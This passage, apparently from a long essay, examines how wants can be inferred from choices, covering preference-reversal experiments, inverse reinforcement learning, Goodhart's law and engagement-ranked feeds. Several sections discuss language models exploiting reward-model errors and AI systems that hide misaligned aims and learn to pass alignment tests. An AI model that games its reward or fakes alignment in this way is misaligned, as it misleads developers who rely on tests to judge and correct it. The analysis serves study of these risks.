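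The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the participants hadn't taken imaginary bets seriously, so in 1979 they repeated the experiment with real money. The reversals persisted. But people can learn to avoid them. Suppose a woman values the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $4, yet prefers the safe bet. A trader can sell her the long shot for $5, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for $4. She ends up with no bet and a dollar less. When Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) traded with participants in roughly this way, most soon stopped contradicting themselves. They might have discovered what they had wanted all along, but they might equally have settled on a preference because contradicting themselves lost them money.

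People can also give reasons for choices they didn't make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which they found more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the fifteen rounds, they used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time, they explained why they had chosen the face they had actually rejected, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only that face had.

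The experimenters called this choice blindness. Politeness is a weak explanation, because most of the participants who had noticed nothing said that they would certainly notice such a trick. A better one is that a preference between two strangers' faces is too weak to remember. The gardener would surely notice if her roses were replaced with gravel. Still, the experiment shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence that somebody has looked up a preference and reported it.

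People also tend to say they would pay more than they actually do. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (James Murphy and colleagues, 2005) combined 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they or others actually paid. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, so someone who actually paid £20 would typically have said £27. A few studies found far larger gaps, and the size depended partly on how researchers asked. Actual payment is a better guide to what people will buy, but not always to how much they care, since someone with no money may care a great deal and pay nothing.

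Choosing can even change what people say they prefer without changing how they act. In *Repeated response execution and inhibition alter subjective preferences*, participants repeatedly responded to a picture of one mug and held back from responding to a picture of another. They then rated the first mug higher than similar mugs and the second lower, but they were no quicker to move towards the first or away from the second.

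Researchers can now run the same comparisons on AI models, which can answer thousands of such questions. With people, the results make it hard to know whether to trust their choices or their words when working out what they want. Relying on choices and ignoring words, as economists often do, has problems too, and these remain even for an observer who has seen every choice a person will ever make.

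### One record of choices, three sets of wants

Engineers would like machines to learn what people want by watching them. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning. Whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that scores well, the inverse method starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function, or scoring rule, that explains it. This requires some assumption about how well the person pursues rewards.

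Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the missing part a planner. A planner, *p*, is a rule that turns a reward function, *R*, into a policy, which is an account of what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all her good sense, biases and bad habits. The observer sees only the policy, *p*(*R*), and has to work out both *p* and *R*. This is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what they are.

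Suppose that a woman buys roses every spring when she could have bought gravel. Here are three explanations of her choices, with what each would imply for someone who wanted to help her get a high score:

| Explanation | Score for roses | Score for gravel | How she chooses | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward *R* | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher score | Roses |
| Perverse, with reward −*R* | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower score | Gravel |
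| Habitual, with no reward | 0 | 0 | Always buys roses | Either |

Observing more of her choices can't tell the three explanations apart. Suppose that one year blight makes roses a bad buy, and she chooses gravel. The rational explanation is that blighted roses score −1 and gravel scores 0, and she takes the higher score. The perverse explanation is that blighted roses score 1 and gravel scores 0, and she takes the lower. The habitual explanation is that she buys roses unless there is blight. Any other choice would also fit all three, because the perverse explanation reverses both the scores and the way she uses them, and the habitual one just lists what she does. The problem remains even if the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

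Asking her doesn't solve the problem either, because saying "I love roses" is also behaviour, and so part of her policy. On the perverse explanation, she says it because it is the worst thing she could say for getting what she wants. This is absurd, but to rule it out the observer has to assume that people usually try to tell the truth about their wants, and the observer can't get that assumption from the record of her behaviour.

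Any reward function fits her behavior, since for each one there is some planner that ignores it and produces exactly what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how badly a helper could do if it made no assumptions. Whatever the helper does, she might have a reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

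### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

Scientists often face this kind of problem, because any set of measurements fits endless theories. They usually prefer a simple one, a principle known as Occam's razor. The perverse explanation of the gardener looks needlessly complicated, so this principle should rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two minus signs turns a program for the rational explanation into one for the perverse explanation. One reverses the scores that represent what the person wants, and the other reverses how the person uses those scores to choose. The minus signs add very little length, however long the original program is, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's wants from their opposite.

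The habitual explanation is even shorter, because every explanation has to produce her policy and this one contains almost nothing else. Another very short explanation gives a score of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. Under that explanation she is perfectly rational, and even her mistakes, such as burning dinner or missing a train, count as things she wanted.

A sensible explanation also has to identify which of her actions were mistakes and how serious each one was. For example, psychologists have found that people will pay more for wine or chocolate after thinking about an irrelevant high number, such as the last digits of their social security number. A complete explanation would have to include how much this bias raised this woman's offer for this bottle, and why it seems to affect chocolate more than wine. A program containing all this information would probably be longer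 than one that merely reproduced her behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this last step is a conjecture. They argue for it partly from people's disagreements about what is rational. Consider a choice between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. But when the choice is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, many of the same people choose the chance of $5 million. The only difference is that both options in the first choice include an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, which the second choice replaces with an 89 per cent chance of nothing. Under the last of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, changing a part that both options share should not change which one a person prefers.

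When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied this puzzle in 1974, people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the rational answer isn't obvious even to the person choosing, a description of her behaviour probably doesn't contain it in any simple form.

The argument also has a technical gap, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation took a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann rule out such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. Their point about minus signs is more secure, because it holds in any language that can express a minus sign briefly. It is also a serious problem on its own, since a helper that got the sign wrong would do as much harm as it could.

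### Assumptions that restore an answer

People often agree about what another person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. For example, a friend who sees the gardener trip over a hose never considers that she wanted to fall.

Engineers can build such assumptions into a machine. The most common is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what they want most but sometimes slip, and slip less often when more is at stake. In a standard version, the odds that someone chooses roses over gravel are *e* raised to the power β*d*, where *d* is how much more she wants roses and β is how reliably she acts on her wants. If she buys roses nine times out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1, so β*d* is about 2.2. If β is 1, she wants roses 2.2 units more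 than gravel. If β is 2, the difference is 1.1 units, and if β is −1, she wants gravel more. The machine can calculate β*d* from her purchases, but somebody has to tell it β before it can calculate *d*, or at least tell it that β is positive before it can work out which she wants more.

This assumption works well for random mistakes. It fails when people repeat the same mistake, because the machine will interpret a regular mistake as a strong preference. If a man trying to quit smoking relapses every Friday, the machine will infer that he wants to smoke on Fridays.

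Other models include particular human weaknesses. For example, a woman might value a cake at 6 and feeling well the next day, which requires skipping the cake, at 10. She discounts the future by dividing each value by one plus the number of days until it arrives. Two days beforehand, the cake is worth 6 ÷ 3, or 2, and feeling well is worth 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5, so she resolves not to buy it. At the bakery, the cake is worth 6 and feeling well is worth 10 ÷ 2, or 5, so she buys it.

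A machine that assumed she was rational and didn't discount the future would conclude from the purchase that she valued the cake more. A machine that assumed this kind of discounting could conclude from the same purchase that she valued her health more, and that a helpful route home would avoid the bakery. Owain Evans and colleagues have written programs that infer people's preferences together with biases of this kind, but the researchers had to decide in advance which biases to look for.

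Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions, with enough data, will determine the rest. They mention a promising attempt in which a program first assumes noisy rationality, then adjusts its model of the planner to fit someone who makes systematic errors. They also warn that a machine with the wrong model can be disastrously overconfident. A recommender system that treats every click as a sign of wanting makes a strong assumption about human reasoning, even if its designers don't realize it.

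Evidence from inside the brain could help, since their result concerns only behaviour. If researchers found that a woman's brain compares predicted outcomes before she buys roses, they could reject the explanation that she acts from a fixed habit. The perverse explanation would be harder to reject. A circuit that picks the highest value may do the same job as one that picks the lowest cost, and the scientist chooses whether to call the number inside it "value" or "cost". To decide which label fits, the scientist would have to connect the number with something else, such as the woman's pleasure or what she would approve of on reflection.

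### Looking for a common cause

In everyday life, people's choices, words and feelings mostly agree on what they want. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, a review of psychological tests, says that "wanting" and "liking" should generally rise and fall together, with addiction as the most prominent exception. People who enjoy gardening tend to do it, talk about it and notice other people's gardens. This is why the single word "want" has been enough for most purposes. The signs disagree most clearly when a drug or illness acts on one part of the system that produces them, when people choose something unappealing out of duty or fear, and when people are asked for a forecast, price or explanation that they have to come up with on the spot.

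People's choices, words and feelings might agree because they have a common cause, or only because people's habits keep them consistent. Carolyn Morillo and Schroeder both propose that the common cause is the brain's dopamine system. Morillo, who defends a pleasure theory, identifies the system's activity with pleasure, and Schroeder identifies it with learning. The rats that lost nearly all their dopamine but still enjoyed sugar are strong evidence against Morillo. They are also a problem for Schroeder, because they could still learn to dislike a sweet taste. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) concluded that the system only makes rewards attractive, and is not responsible for pleasure or for learning about it. Schroeder could reply that other kinds of learning from reward do depend on dopamine, but he would then have to explain why those kinds are the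 ones that matter.

A better test is to change the supposed cause and see whether all the signs change with it. Salt shortage passes this test in rats. It made them approach the lever, lick their lips at it, enjoy the salt water and drink nearly eight times as much of a weaker salt solution overnight. When their salt levels recovered, the lever lost much of its attraction, even though they hadn't tasted the strong solution again. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that dopamine neurons also responded differently, becoming less active when rats with enough salt tasted a salty solution and more active when salt-deprived rats did. By contrast, changing dopamine alone affects how hard an animal works for a reward but not how much it seems to enjoy it.

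Salt hunger may therefore well be one thing with many signs. But it is also about the simplest want an animal can have, because it is for a single substance that the body needs. Nobody has found anything comparable for a love of gardens. The woman who loves gardens may simply have learned, over many years, to choose, praise and enjoy the same things.

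## What happens when a measure of wanting is optimised

When a person's choices, words and feelings mostly agree, any one of them is a fair guide to what she wants. A bookseller who remembers what a customer bought last year can usually recommend something she will enjoy. But suppose a machine searches a million titles for the one she is most likely to buy. Some of them are books she would buy and then regret, and a wider search is more likely to find them.

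*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation can cause the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It calls this collapse a Goodhart effect.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

A man chooses his wife's birthday present by noticing how long she looks at each thing in a shop window. She looks longer at things she wants, but she also lingers when she can't read a label or a bus is blocking the road. The thing she looks at longest probably attracts her, but chance has probably lengthened her gaze too, so she will tend to want it less than her gaze suggests. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and it affects every inexact measure.

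Extremal Goodhart happens when a search goes beyond the range in which people saw the measure work. A widower has had between zero and four visitors a week, and his daughter has seen that he is happier in weeks with more. If she arranges forty visitors in one week, he will be miserable. His happiness may have been levelling off all along, too gradually for her to notice, or a new problem may take over at higher numbers, such as having no time to sleep. *Embedded Agency* relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between estimating within known data and estimating beyond it.

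In causal Goodhart, someone's attempt to raise a measure changes how it is connected to the goal. Suppose a host wants her guests to enjoy themselves and judges this by how late they stay. If she locks the front door, they will stay whether or not they are enjoying themselves. If she stops the clocks, bored guests will lose track of time as well as happy ones. If she keeps pouring wine, guests may enjoy the party more, but some will stay because they are unfit to drive. In each case, how late a guest stays becomes a worse guide to how much he is enjoying the party.

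Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. An old woman wants affection and takes regular visits as a sign of it, so a swindler who notices this starts visiting every Sunday. If she announces that her most frequent visitor will inherit the house, she gives her nephews a reason to do the same. Manheim and Garrabrant call the result of such a reward a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras for the money.

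### What a noisy score can still achieve

Regressional Goodhart can be fairly mild, so it is not in itself a reason to distrust all optimisation. Suppose that each option has a true value to someone, and that a machine is given only a score, which is the true value plus an error. The value and the error are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Since value and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score. An option that scores 4 therefore has an expected true value of 2.

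The table shows the average result of picking the option with the highest score, and the average result the machine could have achieved if it could have chosen using the true values.

| Options searched | Score of the winner | True value of the winner | Highest true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The score exaggerates by more and more as the search widens, but the person still gets a better option each time.

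Someone who knows how noisy the scores are can also correct for it, which is why *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat. When every score is equally noisy, the correction removes the bias from expectations but leaves the same option ranked first. It can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one option scores 3 with an error variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, and another scores 4 with an error variance of 4. Their expected true values are 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5, and 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, so the option with the lower score is the better choice.

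All this depends on large errors being extremely rare. Under the bell curve, errors above 4 are about 43 times rarer than errors above 3, and errors above 6 are about 290 times rarer than errors above 5. If the chance of an error above some large number *t* is instead 1/*t*³, errors above 6 are only 1.7 times rarer than errors above 5. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

Among a thousand options, the largest error is now typically about 10, and among a million, about 100. True values still follow the bell curve, so the largest rises only from 3.2 to 4.9. The highest-scoring option in a wide search therefore nearly always has an enormous error, and because errors are unrelated to value, it is hardly better than an option picked at random. Options that score above 10 have an average true value of about 0.3, and those that score above 100, about 0.03. Mild selection still helps,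 so the average true value first rises as the machine selects more strictly, then falls back towards zero.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this happens under general conditions:

- the error is independent of the true value, and the true value has a finite average;
- when two errors add up to something huge, it is nearly always because one of them is huge (formally, the chance that two errors together exceed a very large number is about twice the chance that one does);
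- very high true values are much rarer than very large errors, so that the ratio of their probabilities above *t* shrinks to zero even after somebody multiplies it by *t* raised to some power greater than 1.

They also proved a reassuring result for errors that become rare quickly enough as they get larger, as under the bell curve. If the error is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, demanding higher and higher scores raises the expected true value without limit.

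The distinction matters for language models, which developers often train with a reward model, a program that learns from people's judgements to predict which replies they will like. To stop the language model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, developers add a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues showed that developers can't rely on this penalty if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A language model could behave as before 999 times in a thousand, and once give a reply that the reward model wrongly scores at a million. Its average score would rise by about a thousand. When the errors are heavy-tailed, the original model already gives such replies often enough that the penalty for giving them slightly more often can be tiny.

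Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two real reward models by scoring thousands of random strings and thousands of passages from a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one set of plots was ambiguous. The result is only mildly reassuring, because both reward models were small even for 2024, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Independence is also doubtful in practice, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, since a system that finds a way to cheat may well do damage in the process.

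### When cheating has a cost

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The outcome that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic fits only the weak form, because the person ends up no worse off than if nobody had optimised anything.

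Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that errors are independent of value. They also named a benign form, in which the measure becomes less and less informative but the true value keeps rising. The bell-curve example is benign. Among all options, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). Among options that score above 5, it is less than 0.25. Two options in that range are probably both excellent, but the score is little help in choosing between them.

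Let *a* be the variance of the true value, *b* the variance of the error, and *c* their covariance, which is negative when large errors tend to accompany low values. If both follow bell curves, options that score above a high threshold *m* have an expected true value of roughly *m* × (*a* + *c*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + 2*c*). With *a* and *b* at 1 and *c* at 0, this gives half the score, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence doesn't change the benign result, but they assume the true value varies more than the error does.

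That assumption matters. If *a* is 1, *b* is 4 and *c* is −1.5, the fraction is −0.5 ÷ 2, or −0.25, so each extra point of score brings a quarter of a point less true value, even without a heavy tail. A gardening system would be in this position if tricks such as artificial turf earned far more points than good gardening and usually killed something.

The harm can be much worse when the errors have a heavy tail. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, options have an average value of 1 and never fall below 0, and the largest errors come mostly from the least valuable options. In one version, options that score above 100 have an average value of about 0.0001. Surprisingly, the average value falls even faster as scores rise if the tail is somewhat lighter, because an error of a given size is a surer sign of a worthless option.

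Competition for resources could link errors and values in this way, since money that the system spends on turf can't buy compost. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) credits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell with a formal version of this idea, in which leaving some human preferences out of an AI's objective can be catastrophic once the AI makes the best possible use of its resources. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews the mathematical results and suggests that the severity of Goodhart's law depends mainly on the relative thickness of the two tails, though it notes that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. The bell-curve example with costly tricks suggests that anyone assessing a measure should also ask which resources cheating would use up.

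### A user with two minds

Social media companies have been optimising a measure of wanting for years. They rank posts by engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent on the page, assuming that people engage with what they like. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a mathematical model to show how this could fail even if a company cared only about its users' happiness.

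Their user has two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. If a video appeals to the impulsive self, she watches the next one without thinking. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing how the impulsive self behaves.

Suppose the gardener is using an app that shows short gardening videos. While her reflective self is interested, each video is worth *v* to her. Watching it costs her 1, which is the value of whatever else she could have been doing. After each video, there is a probability *q* that her interest continues. Each video also has a probability *p* of hooking her impulsive self, which can keep her watching after the interest has gone. On average:

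- she watches 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*) videos;
- she gains (*v* − 1)/(1 − *q*) − *p*/(1 − *p*).

Let *v* be 2 and *q* be 0.8. If nothing hooks her, she watches five videos and gains 5. When *p* is 1/2, she watches six and gains 4. When *p* is 3/4, she watches eight and gains 2. When *p* is 5/6, she watches ten and gains nothing. The company's figures improve steadily up to that point, but if it makes the videos any more compulsive, she deletes the app.

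The company could also have raised her average to eight videos by making them interesting for longer, with *q* at 0.875 and *p* at 0. She would then have gained 8 instead of 2. Someone looking only at session length couldn't tell which change the company had made.

Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that all temptation is bad. Suppose that the more tempting videos are also better, so that *v* rises from 2 towards 3 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1. The gardener's gain now climbs to about 6.5, at a little over six videos, and then falls to zero at more than fourteen. Up to six videos, the company would be right to think that longer sessions meant a happier user, but it can't tell from session length when it has passed the best point.

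This model is not evidence about any actual app. It also treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

### What engagement ranking does in practice

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 audit of Twitter, now X, that tested how well engagement matches what people say they want. The researchers recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of posts for each: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the two sets mixed in random order and said for each post, among other things, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

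Overall, people rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The posts the algorithm chose also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

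These results don't show that engagement is worthless as a measure of what people want. On posts in general, the algorithm did about as well as showing the newest posts first, or a little better, but on political posts it did worse by the users' own account. The effects are small, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Still, the algorithm had a great deal of information about each person, so one might have expected it to do clearly better than chronological order.

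A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), looked at people's values instead of their opinions of particular posts. In September and October 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users of X which of 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, mattered most to them, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted among those posts had an average correlation of −0.15 with the user's own. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

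Epstein and colleagues think replies may be responsible. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies matched much less well, and Democrats' replies on average went to posts that conflicted with their values. People often reply to argue. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A woman who loves wildlife and often replies to correct people who want to drain marshes may therefore get a feed full of their posts. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on individual behaviour covered only 149 people who liked, reposted or replied to anything. If the explanation is right, the company's mistake was partly to rely so heavily on replies, when likes were better evidence of what she values.

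### Why stated preferences don't settle it

Both audits use what people say to evaluate the algorithm, but people mispredict their feelings and exaggerate what they would pay. So a mismatch between engagement and people's answers doesn't by itself show which of the two is wrong.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by people's answers, picking the ten best-rated of the roughly twenty posts each person had judged. The new selection was happier, less angry and less partisan. The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from including fewer posts by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People apparently wanted a more pleasant feed in which they heard less from those who disagreed with them.

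Some might call that a bias and others a reasonable wish, but picking ten posts out of twenty is very weak optimisation, and about half of the twenty had come from the engagement algorithm. A company could choose from millions of posts. It couldn't ask people about every one, so it would have to predict their answers from the few it had, as many platforms already do to some extent. Some predictions would be wrong, and a search through millions of posts would favour those whose predicted approval was too high. A headline that makes people feel thoughtful for approving of it might also do very well.

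### Can a concept fail as a measure does?

Manheim and Garrabrant write about measures rather than concepts like wanting. Their definition still helps separate three situations in which someone might say that the concept of wanting breaks down, though they make no such claim themselves.

In one, a machine maximises a proxy for what somebody wants, as an engagement-ranked feed does. Goodhart's law clearly applies.

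In another, developers test AI systems for wanting the right thing and keep the ones that pass. They are selecting on a sign of wanting, so the law applies again in all its forms. If they test a thousand systems and keep the best, its score will be partly luck. If they designed the test for weaker systems, a pass may mean something different for strong ones. If they train systems on the test itself, they may teach them to pass it without changing their aims. And a system that secretly prefers gravel has a reason to talk about roses, because the developers keep the systems that pass.

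Suppose there are a thousand gardening systems, half with the right aims. The test passes 495 of the 500 good systems and 50 of the 500 bad ones, so a system that passes has a 91 per cent chance of being good. The developers then retrain the 455 failures until they pass too. If this corrects the aims of half the bad ones and only teaches the other half what to say, all thousand systems now pass and the number of good ones rises from 500 to 725. But a system that passes now has only a 73 per cent chance of being good, and an owner who still trusts the old figure will give some bad systems more freedom than she should.

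In the remaining situation, people apply a concept to something unlike the cases they formed it on, and nothing has been pushing towards a mistaken answer. A botanist might ask whether a plant that turns towards the light wants sun. Nobody bred the plant to seem as if it had wants. If she concluded that it would also know when to stop, she would be wrong because she had extended an inference further than the evidence supported, as people once did with whales. That would be an ordinary failure of extrapolation rather than a Goodhart effect, because no optimisation caused it.

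Extremal Goodhart also involves extrapolation, so the two can look the same from outside. They differ in how the observer came across the unusual case. In the bell-curve example, the error averages 0 for an option picked at random, so the score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the error averages 2.29 for the winner out of a thousand. Similarly, someone who applies the concept of wanting to an unselected system may be too generous or too harsh, and studying more such systems will gradually show which. If the system is the winner of a search, they should expect from the start to be too generous.

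Chatbots' training favours replies that people like, and people presumably like replies that seem warm and attentive. A chatbot may therefore seem concerned for its user partly because training selected for apparent concern. The concern could still be real, but the appearance of it is weaker evidence than it would be in a stranger. The chatbot's behaviour in situations that no rater ever judged would be better evidence.

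### Finding out whether a sign survives selection

Suppose developers want to know whether they can choose gardening systems by persistence, measured by how often a system returns to the roses after someone blocks its way. They need a second measure not used for selection, such as the owner's opinion of the garden a year later. First they find the correlation between the two measures among unselected systems. Then they pick the most persistent system out of 10, out of 100 and out of 1,000, repeat this many times, and see how the owners' opinions change as the pool grows.

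If the two measures differ only by chance and both follow bell curves, their correlation predicts how good the selected systems will be. With a correlation of 0.71, the most persistent of 10 systems should on average be about 1.09 standard deviations better than the mean by the owners' judgement, and the most persistent of 1,000 about 2.29 better. If the real figures match these predictions, persistence still tracks the owners' judgement under that much selection. If the most persistent of 1,000 are only 0.5 better, something other than chance is responsible, perhaps that the most persistent systems are the ones that won't let their owners into the garden.

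A social media company could do the same with a feed. It could rank posts by how people say they feel about them, choose the top 10 from 20, then from 200, then from 2,000, and ask a random sample of users a week later whether they were glad they had read what they were shown. The audits of Twitter and X each examined one algorithm at a single level of selection, so they can't show how selective a feed can be before engagement stops being a useful measure.

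Selecting among finished systems also puts less pressure on a measure of wanting than training new ones to score well on it, because training can create behaviour that none of the original systems had. A sign of wanting that stays reliable under selection might fail under training, so developers would have to test it under both. They would also need to test it on systems that know about the test and have some reason to pass. Persistence might be more reliable than a system's description of its own aims, which is easy to fake. A system that keeps the roses alive through a drought has had to do the work, whatever its reasons.

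Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several measures to weaken Goodhart's law. If developers average four signs whose errors are independent and as large as in the bell-curve example, the winner out of a thousand has an expected true value of 2.90, compared with 2.29 for one sign. But four signs taken from the same daily photograph would share its errors, so one sheet of green plastic would make all four wrong.

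Even if a sign does well in a test, the result holds only for searches about as strong as those used in the test. Kwa and colleagues recognised this problem when testing their reward models. Even 30,000 random samples give little information about the rarest errors, so they also ran a program that deliberately altered text to raise its score. The program found only modest gains, but a strong optimiser would search better and might find larger ones.

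## Do more capable systems have more consistent goals?

Developers who pick the most persistent gardening system still have to find out what it will persist in doing. That would be easier if capable systems tended to have consistent goals. Researchers could then work out a capable system's utility function, the rule that gives each outcome a number, and use it to predict the system's behaviour, much as people predict one another from what they want. Some writers on AI risk expect goals to become more consistent as systems become more capable, because inconsistent goals waste resources and a capable system will tend to stop wasting them.

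### The cost of going round in circles

The first two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions are completeness (the agent can compare any two gambles) and transitivity (its preferences never run in a circle). The third, continuity, concerns small changes in the odds, and the fourth, independence, concerns mixtures of gambles. The theorem gives no reason to expect an agent to meet these conditions. Coherence arguments are meant to supply one, usually by showing that an agent that breaks a condition can end up worse off by its own standards.

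The best known is the money pump. Suppose a gardening system prefers an apple tree to a birch, a birch to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple tree, and will pay £1 to swap a tree for one it prefers. It starts with an apple tree. A trader sells it a cherry for the apple tree and £1, then a birch for the cherry and £1, then an apple tree for the birch and £1. It is back to an apple tree but has £3 less, and after a hundred rounds it has lost £300. No utility function fits these preferences, because the apple tree would need a higher number than the birch, the birch than the cherry, and the cherry than the apple tree.

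A system that looks ahead can escape this trader. It predicts that if it takes the birch, it will then swap it for an apple tree, and it prefers the cherry to the apple. So it pays £1 for the cherry and stops. Philosophers have designed longer series of offers to catch agents that plan ahead, but these work only under further assumptions about how the agent plans.

Real systems may also never meet such a trader. Defenders of the argument can reply that a system can lose money without anyone cheating it. If it digs up an apple tree to plant a cherry, then the cherry to plant a birch, then the birch to plant an apple tree, it pays the nursery every time and never finishes the garden. Developers who reward finished gardens will train this out, but training only removes cycles that come up often enough to reduce the reward. The people who traded bets in Chu and Chu's experiment soon stopped contradicting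 themselves about those bets, but this doesn't show that they became consistent about anything else.

Completeness is harder to defend than transitivity. Suppose a system doesn't rank an apple tree against a pond. It might swap the tree for a pond, then swap the pond for an apple tree with a broken branch, ending up with something worse than it started with. It can avoid this by keeping a record of what it has given up and refusing anything worse. It would then keep the pond, still without ranking ponds against apple trees.

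A better argument for completeness does not depend on a trader. Suppose the system cares about vegetables and roses but has no exchange rate between them, so it refuses any deal that reduces either. Next week it will get one of two equally likely offers: ten more kilos of vegetables for one rose bush, or ten more rose bushes for one kilo of vegetables. It will refuse either one. If it instead committed in advance to accept whichever came, it would gain 4.5 kilos and 4.5 bushes on average. A system that makes such commitments acts as if it had an exchange rate. This gives a capable planner a reason to fill gaps in its preferences, at least for choices it can foresee, but does not determine which exchange rate the planner will adopt.

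Rohin Shah has a different objection, which would apply even if every system met all four conditions. A utility function can assign numbers to whole histories of the world instead of to the state of the garden at the end. One such function assigns 1 to the history in which the system swaps trees three hundred times and pays £300, and 0 to every other history. By that function, the system maximises its utility perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann used the same method to count a woman's burnt dinners as things she wanted. Any behaviour maximises some function of this kind, so an owner who knows only that a system is a utility maximiser can't tell whether it will resist being switched off.

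The usual reply is to allow only functions of outcomes, such as which trees are standing and how much money is left. The tree-swapper then fails the test, as it should. But this restriction is justified only if the system cares about outcomes and not about how it acts, which doesn't follow from the theorem. Training might make a system care this way, since people build AI systems to get things done. But people also train them to be polite and honest while doing those things, and the kind of agent Carlsmith hopes for, which won't lie even to prevent more lies, cares about its own actions.

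### How many values could become one

Consistent preferences needn't be simple. The gardener could have precise exchange rates between roses, her daughter's wedding, the neighbour's sycamore and a thousand other things, and nobody could lead her through a series of trades that lost her money and gained her nothing. To justify the fear of a machine that sacrifices everything to one goal, we would also need some process that reduces many values to few.

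Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposes one in *Value systematization*. He defines it as an agent learning to represent its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they made Newton's mechanics a special case of general relativity. His clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about maximising welfare, a goal that accounts for many of those intuitions and gives answers where they conflict.

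Ngo thinks simplicity competes with what he calls conservatism, the tendency to preserve the values and goals one already has. Utilitarians have to accept many conclusions that other people find repugnant, so utilitarianism attracts people who care far more about simplicity. In other areas people hardly systematise at all; few feel any need, for example, for a theory that unifies their tastes in food.

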